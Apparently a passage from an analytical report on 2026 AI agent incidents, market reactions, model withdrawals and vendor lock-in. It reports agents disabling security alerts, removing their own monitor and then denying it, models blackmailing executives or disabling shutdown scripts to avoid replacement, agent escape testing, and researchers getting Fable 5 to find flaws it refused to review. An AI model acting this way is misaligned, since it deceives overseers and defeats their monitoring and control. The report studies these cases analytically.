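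On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down. He wrote that an extra year or two for alignment research could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). That month, one of OpenAI's research models briefly gained limited internet access through a configuration error, and the company paused training again. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the error to 2 September, but The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the pause ended on 1 October, which would put its start on 20 September. At the end of September, OpenAI shelved the release of its new model GPT-6.1 Astra because of security problems.

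Before training resumed, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents found previously unknown weaknesses, which the company repaired. OpenAI said they had not found an easily exploited route to the internet that its monitors would miss. The company also barred its most advanced models from using the internet during training.

Two days after training resumed, an OpenAI agent doing an internal coding job switched off alerts meant for the company's security team. On 6 October another agent removed its own monitor, then told a programmer that it hadn't. OpenAI disclosed both cases on 20 October, along with several others in which agents had launched software with monitoring turned off. The company did not know whether the agents had been overzealous in following instructions or tended to evade monitoring. The same week, METR and Redwood Research, another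 AI safety organisation, reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system.

The agents in the October cases were doing ordinary programming, so banning internet access during training would not necessarily have prevented these cases. The cases also affected the monitoring that OpenAI had been strengthening. The situation resembles the period between the two 737 MAX crashes, when regulators thought the problem was under control, though no one died in the OpenAI incidents and the company found these cases itself.

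The Korea Times reports that governments in the United States and elsewhere faced calls for tighter oversight, but President Trump urged the industry to police itself. Advocacy organisations sued Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they had knowingly built models capable of causing catastrophic harm. The lawsuit could eventually make vendors pay for harm to third parties, but court cases usually last much longer than public attention does.

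Anthropic also delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*, which reports on the company's October prospectus. In Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, Amodei promises to take as long as necessary to be confident that Anthropic's systems are safe. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators on its own but will otherwise slow down only if the rest of the industry does. This is the same reluctance to go first that Farrell and Saloner described, but among developers.

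### What customers did

The best revenue figures come from Anthropic, which had to file accounts before selling shares to the public. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that revenue rose from $11.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $16.96 billion in the third, when the main incidents happened. *Anthropic IPO prospectus*, also from Financial Express, gives a total of $16.29 billion for the first half of the year, which implies $4.73 billion for the first quarter.

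| Quarter of 2026 | Anthropic's revenue | Increase on the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| First | $4.73 billion | – |
| Second | $11.56 billion | $6.83 billion, or 144% |
| Third | $16.96 billion | $5.40 billion, or 47% |

Growth therefore slowed in the quarter of the attack. The news may have made some customers hold back, but tougher competition could also have slowed growth, and no company can more than double its revenue every quarter for long. Mowshowitz expected growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter.

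OpenAI's figures are less certain. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* reports a rise of nearly 50% from the second quarter, but relies on one unnamed person familiar with the matter. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026), also second-hand, reports that ChatGPT had about 100 million paying customers, slightly more than in the previous quarter. OpenAI's own forecasts also need caution. In October it put its annualised revenue (a year's revenue at the current rate) at about $50 billion. Landymore's *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (2026) reports that this was $20 billion less than OpenAI had told investors a month before. Some observers saw the gap as an admission that AI companies' business models were less robust than their leaders had claimed, but it does not show that customers left.

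Rising revenue can hide customer departures. Anthropic reported a net revenue retention rate of about 900%, meaning that for every $100 its customers had spent a year earlier, the same group was now spending about $900. The rate would be the same if 30 of every 100 customers had left and the other 70 were each spending nearly 13 times as much as before. CrowdStrike's gross retention rate is a better measure of how many customers stay. Anthropic's figure also covers a full year, and less than three months of it came after the Hugging Face attack.

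Customers had little direct reason to leave. An unreleased model caused most of the damage in July, during a test, and the victims were outsiders. The wholesaler's own agent would have processed its invoices as usual that month. In the earlier example of 1,000 firms, buyers did not switch when the benefits of safety went to other people, and customers' behaviour in 2026 is consistent with that. The year's events are therefore little evidence of what firms would do if their own agents harmed them.

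Before the attack, executives had worried more about customers leaving over price. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) quotes Matt Rogers, head of the consumer-technology company Mill, calling the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential". In October OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra for high-volume work such as invoice processing, at half the price of two of its other models. A wholesaler that read about the attack in July could therefore buy a cheaper agent for its invoices three months later, but it could not buy a finished version of Scientist AI.

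### Where the money went

Investors were not deterred either. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that the shares rose on a day when American stock indexes fell to seven-month lows. The prospectus had already listed "self-preserving behaviors" and behaviour resembling blackmail among the risks of the company's models, according to Arizona Daily Star's *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*. Some investors had cut their valuation of the company from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion in October, but after seeing financial details, not after a safety incident.

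In the same period, Canada and Germany promised LawZero money, and LawZero turned to shorter-term goals. But Anthropic raised hundreds of times as much in one day. The governments' announcement alone does not establish that the incidents prompted the funding.

Most of the changes OpenAI announced were to containment and monitoring: stronger isolation, no internet access during training, repaired software and better ways to shut agents down. Its alignment research might change how it trains models, but the result would still be an agent. No large group of customers or investors visibly moved to a safer design, and no finished one was available to customers. Kingdon's theory would predict this, because developers adopted solutions they already knew how to build.

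### Whether a larger failure would end the use of agents

One view is that a serious enough failure would discredit agents as a class, as the Hindenburg did airships. Bengio is hopeful that people can change direction quickly when they see danger, and cites the response to the pandemic. Within weeks, governments and firms did things they would have thought impossible a month earlier. If a failure hurt many firms that used agents, and investigators traced it to a training method that every vendor used, switching vendors would not help.

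The other view is that vendors would repair the fault and carry on. In Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, the analyst Rolfes describes agent failures as an operational risk that grows as agents gain autonomy. He expects such failures to bring lawsuits, tighter regulation, higher security costs, slower deployment or a loss of trust among business customers. These make agents more expensive or slow their spread without requiring firms to stop using them.

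Repairs could strengthen the largest vendors. If every vendor had to spend $50 million a year on containment and outside testing after a disaster, that would be less than 0.1% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate, but half the revenue of a newcomer that brought in $100 million a year. A small company might have to meet the same requirements even if its agent were safer. OpenAI also used its own agents to find weaknesses in its containment, which would be harder for a company with less capable agents.

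Anthropic has strong reasons to repair its agents and keep selling them. By the end of September, it had committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing. That is about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. Predictors could run on much of the computing equipment but might not earn enough to pay for it.

The two views predict different things after a failure:

| Evidence | If agents lose credibility as a class | If vendors repair the fault |
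|---|---|---|
| Sales of vendors that were not involved | They fall too | They hold up or rise as customers change vendor |
| Gross retention | It falls sharply across the industry | It stays near its earlier level |
| Permission to act | Firms take it away or require human approval | Firms keep it and buy more monitoring |
| Later incidents | Similar failures recur after repairs, at several vendors | Failures become rarer for each million tasks |
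| What departing customers choose | People, ordinary software or a predictor | Another agent |

The technical evidence from 2026 somewhat supports the first view. Similar failures occurred at more than one company, OpenAI traced the worst of them to the strategies its models used, and agents interfered with monitoring even after the company had strengthened it. The commercial evidence supports the second view, since revenue rose at Anthropic and, if the unnamed source is right, at OpenAI. The design could be at fault and customers could still keep buying, because the harm has so far fallen mostly on others.

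The most useful missing measurements are gross retention and the number of firms that have withdrawn an agent's permission to act. A company that starts requiring a clerk to approve every payment might still pay its AI vendor as much as before, so the change would not appear in the vendor's revenue. Researchers would also need to count incidents per task, because agents are doing more work each month and total incidents could rise even as each agent became safer.

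Even a failure that discredited agents might come too early to help a safer design. Suppose that major failures happen at random, once every two years on average, and that each leaves firms willing to switch designs for six months. If a safer design takes three years to finish, there is about a 78% chance of at least one major failure before it is ready, but only a 22% chance that firms will be willing to switch when it is ready. If they are not, its developers would have to wait for the next failure, by which time firms would have more agents to replace.

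LawZero could shorten that wait with the first products it plans to demonstrate in 2027, because firms could probably install a guardrail within the six months. But a guardrail could also keep the firms' old agents in use for longer.

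## What happens when a deployed AI model is withdrawn

Firms can also lose a model without a disaster. Between August 2025 and December 2026, OpenAI retired a model that some users loved, the US government forced Anthropic to switch one off, and OpenAI threatened to stop supplying a popular coding tool. These cases provide some small-scale evidence of who resists replacement and how.

### The return of GPT-4o

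When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. So many paying customers objected that the company reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. OpenAI (2026) explains that some subscribers wanted more time to move work such as coming up with creative ideas. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that users also found GPT-5 colder than GPT-4o.

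GPT-4o stayed available for another six months. OpenAI gave 15 days' notice on 29 January 2026 and removed the model from ChatGPT on 13 February, despite renewed protests from users. OpenAI said only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day by then. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025, so this could have been as many as 800,000 people, but OpenAI did not publish the number.

That 0.1% probably understates how attached people were, because OpenAI had restored GPT-4o only for paying customers, who had to select it themselves. If one user in 20 paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the choice. Everyone else got the newer model by default, which suggests that a vendor can move most of its users quickly if the replacement does the same job.

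Software firms had little reason to join the protest. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* states that the retired models would remain available through the company's API, and large organisations could switch on some older models in ChatGPT for a limited period. The resistance therefore came mainly from individuals who liked the model's personality. They would have had even less reason to accept a predictor that answers with a probability, but a wholesaler that uses an agent to process invoices would hardly care about the agent's personality.

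### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. On 12 June it received a government order barring foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using the model, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched the model off for everyone. It also switched off Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that only selected organisations could use.

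The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get around Fable 5's safeguards. *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* (Stan, 2026) describes how the model refused to review some code for security problems but found them when the researchers asked it to fix the code. Anthropic replied that other public models could find the same flaws. It had an interest in saying so, but it later named the models it had tested, so other researchers could check the claim.

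Anthropic obeyed the order while publicly disputing it. The most visible resistance came from security professionals, who could claim that withdrawing the model made others less safe. Within three days, about 100 of them had signed an open letter demanding that the order be reversed, arguing that it took the best tools away from people who defend computer networks.

Customers had an easy substitute in the other Claude models. GitHub (2026) suspended Fable 5 in Copilot, its coding assistant, on 12 June and said that all other Claude models still worked. Vercel, which also offers its customers access to AI models, said the same but added that it did not know whether Fable 5 would return. For a firm that used only basic prompts, changing to an older Claude model might have taken minutes. Nobody has published figures on how long firms took to switch or how much worse their results were. At least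 one developer kept production work on Claude Opus 4.8 and planned to leave it there until Fable 5 had been back and stable for a couple of weeks. The law firm Steptoe concluded that firms should not let critical work depend on a single model.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Access returned the next day, so *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (McCann, 2026) counts 19 days. Customers who used Fable 5 through other companies' cloud services waited longer.

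Anthropic redeployed the model with an additional safeguard, a new classifier (a smaller AI system that looks for dangerous requests and answers). *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time and sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The classifier works much like a guardrail and, as critics of guardrails would expect, helped return the same model to the market.

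The case is a weak test of lock-in because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days. Few firms could have retrained staff or rebuilt a process around it in that time. A model that had run a firm's payments for three years would be harder to remove under the same order.

### The Cursor cutoff that never came

Vendors normally give notice before retiring models. OpenAI, for instance, gave six months' notice that it would remove GPT-5 and o3 from its API on 11 December 2026. Customers of Cursor, a code editor that lets users choose between several companies' models, faced a less routine loss. SpaceX, which had already absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI, bought Cursor for $60 billion in August 2026.

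Two weeks after SpaceX bought Cursor, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor and proposed 12 November as the cutoff date. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) says the company could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms, because Musk's companies had broken contracts before. OpenAI gave 76 days' notice, the longest the contract allowed, but would not supply any future models.

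According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November*, customers could choose another company's model, install OpenAI's own coding extension, or connect Cursor to a personal OpenAI account and pay separately. A personal account would have worked for chat and for agents that programmers directed in the editor, but not for autocomplete, background agents or automations. A team that had automated more of its work would therefore have had more to rebuild.

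Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell said that OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of user traffic, according to The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models*. He had reason to play down the loss, and the average doesn't show how use was spread across users. If 100 programmers each sent 5% of their requests to OpenAI, nobody would lose much, but if five of them used nothing else, those five would have to change how they worked.

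European law would not have helped them much. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) points out that the rules on switching cloud providers protect customers who choose to leave a provider, but not those whose provider withdraws. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) predicted that the dispute would push vendors to tie their models more closely to their own coding tools. That would make it harder for a newcomer to offer a safer model to programmers who wanted to keep their editor.

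No customer had to switch, because OpenAI extended access when the deadline arrived and then announced a new agreement on 2 December. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that the editor, now called Grok Build, offers the whole GPT-6 family. The agreement strengthens protections on how SpaceX can use the models and their outputs, but the companies have not disclosed the financial terms.

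The case therefore can't show how long substitution would have taken. But it suggests that vendors find it hard to give up a large sales channel, even after publicly explaining why they distrust its owner. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reports speculation that OpenAI wanted the revenue before selling shares to the public, and that SpaceX wanted to protect a product it had just bought. Neither company has confirmed this.

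### What vendors spend and what they ask for

Vendors can also resist replacement by influencing the law. Disclosures to the US Senate show that OpenAI's spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024 and about $3 million in 2025. Over the same years, Anthropic's rose from $280,000 to $720,000 and then about $3 million. The disclosures list the subjects and bills a company lobbied on but not which side it took, so higher spending doesn't prove that a company opposed regulation.

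Election spending is easier to interpret. Leading the Future, a political fundraising group, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who contributed personally. The group wants one national framework for AI instead of a different law in each state. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who sponsored a state law requiring large AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

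Anthropic, by contrast, gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. On the day it switched off Fable 5, it said governments should be able to block unsafe deployments if the law sets out a fair and transparent process, but it argued that the order it had just received did not meet that standard. When the model returned, Anthropic called for "strong regulation" applied equally to all leading developers.

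Anthropic could sincerely want both such rules and the industry-wide slowdown its chief executive called for in September, and also benefit from them because they would bind its rivals too. A harder test of a vendor's sincerity would be whether it supported a specific law requiring it to withdraw its most profitable product.

No vendor has yet faced a law requiring it to replace its agents with a different design. The law that Bores sponsored mainly requires planning and disclosure, yet its opponents had more than $100 million to draw on. Vendors could afford to spend far more if their main product were at stake, since Anthropic, for example, takes in $20 million in less than three hours at its third-quarter rate.

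### Models told that they will be replaced

Economic lock-in can keep a technology in use without any action by the technology itself, as happened with the QWERTY keyboard. An AI agent might also resist being replaced, because it can read about a planned replacement and take actions that affect the plan.

In June 2025 Anthropic published a study of what it called agentic misalignment. Researchers placed 16 models from several developers in fictional companies, usually as an agent that handled email. In one scenario, the agent learned from messages that an executive was hiding an affair and planned to replace the agent that afternoon. Some models threatened to reveal the affair, in up to 96% of runs. Models from every developer harmed their employer or its staff in at least some scenarios. Telling the models not to do such things reduced this behaviour but didn't eliminate it.

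The setting was highly contrived. The researchers had placed the threat and the means of blackmail close together and left the model few other ways to prevent its replacement. Anthropic acknowledged this and said it knew of no such case in real use. Its model Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, but in less than 7% of those where it stated that it was being tested. Tests could therefore underestimate the danger, or what a model writes about its situation may only correlate with what it does next.

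Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute objected more broadly to studies of AI scheming. They compared the field to 1970s research on whether apes could learn language, in which enthusiastic scientists relied too much on striking anecdotes and described animals in human terms. A model may threaten an executive because the scenario resembles a thriller in its training data, not because it has any lasting wish to survive. The cause may make little difference to the harm, but it helps predict when the behaviour will recur.

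Unclear instructions can also lead to behaviour that looks like self-preservation. In tests by the non-profit Palisade Research, some models disabled a script that would have shut them down before they finished a set of maths problems. In a similar setup, researchers at Google DeepMind found that the behaviour disappeared once they told the model plainly that the shutdown took priority over the task.

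Anthropic reported in May 2026 that its models since Claude Haiku 4.5, released the previous October, no longer resorted to blackmail in its test. This is encouraging, but a developer can train a model to behave well in a published scenario without removing the tendency elsewhere, and newer models are better at recognising tests. The OpenAI agents that interfered with their monitoring in October were not facing replacement, so their behaviour is not evidence that agents resist it.

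An agent's resistance would matter most during a changeover. If the wholesaler asked its current agent to test a successor, copy the supplier records and close the agent's own account, even a small tendency for the agent to protect itself could bias its test of the successor. The wholesaler could avoid most of this risk by having people or a different vendor's system run the tests, and by removing the old agent's permissions first.

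A model can also gain defenders without intending to. Critics had described a version of GPT-4o as overly agreeable and flattering, and some of its users later campaigned to keep it. Training that rewards a model for pleasing people may make it harder to withdraw, simply because they like it.

### Changing a model and changing a design

In each of these cases, the substitute was another conversational model or agent, and nobody had to put people back in charge of decisions that AI was making. GPT-4o's users moved to a newer chatbot, Fable 5's customers could use an older Claude, and Cursor's customers would still have had several other models to choose from. The first two cases involved lock-in to a model, while in Cursor's case the lock-in would have extended to the vendor for customers who relied on OpenAI.

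The resistance in these cases is therefore, at best, the minimum that a change of design would meet. Even that is uncertain, because some of the objections might not apply. People who missed GPT-4o's warmth were not objecting to the loss of its ability to act, and some of the anger over Fable 5 was about an order that took effect without warning. Firms might object less to a safer agent that did the same work and arrived with a year's notice.

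Losing every AI agent would be a much larger change than losing one model. If the wholesaler had relied on Fable 5, it could have sent its invoices to Opus 4.8 instead. But if the order had covered every AI agent, the firm would have had to process about 1,270 invoices by hand during the 19 days. At ten minutes each, that would have taken about 210 hours. The firm's two supervisors would have worked 192 hours between them in that time, so they would have fallen behind even if they had done nothing else and no supplier had disputed a delivery.
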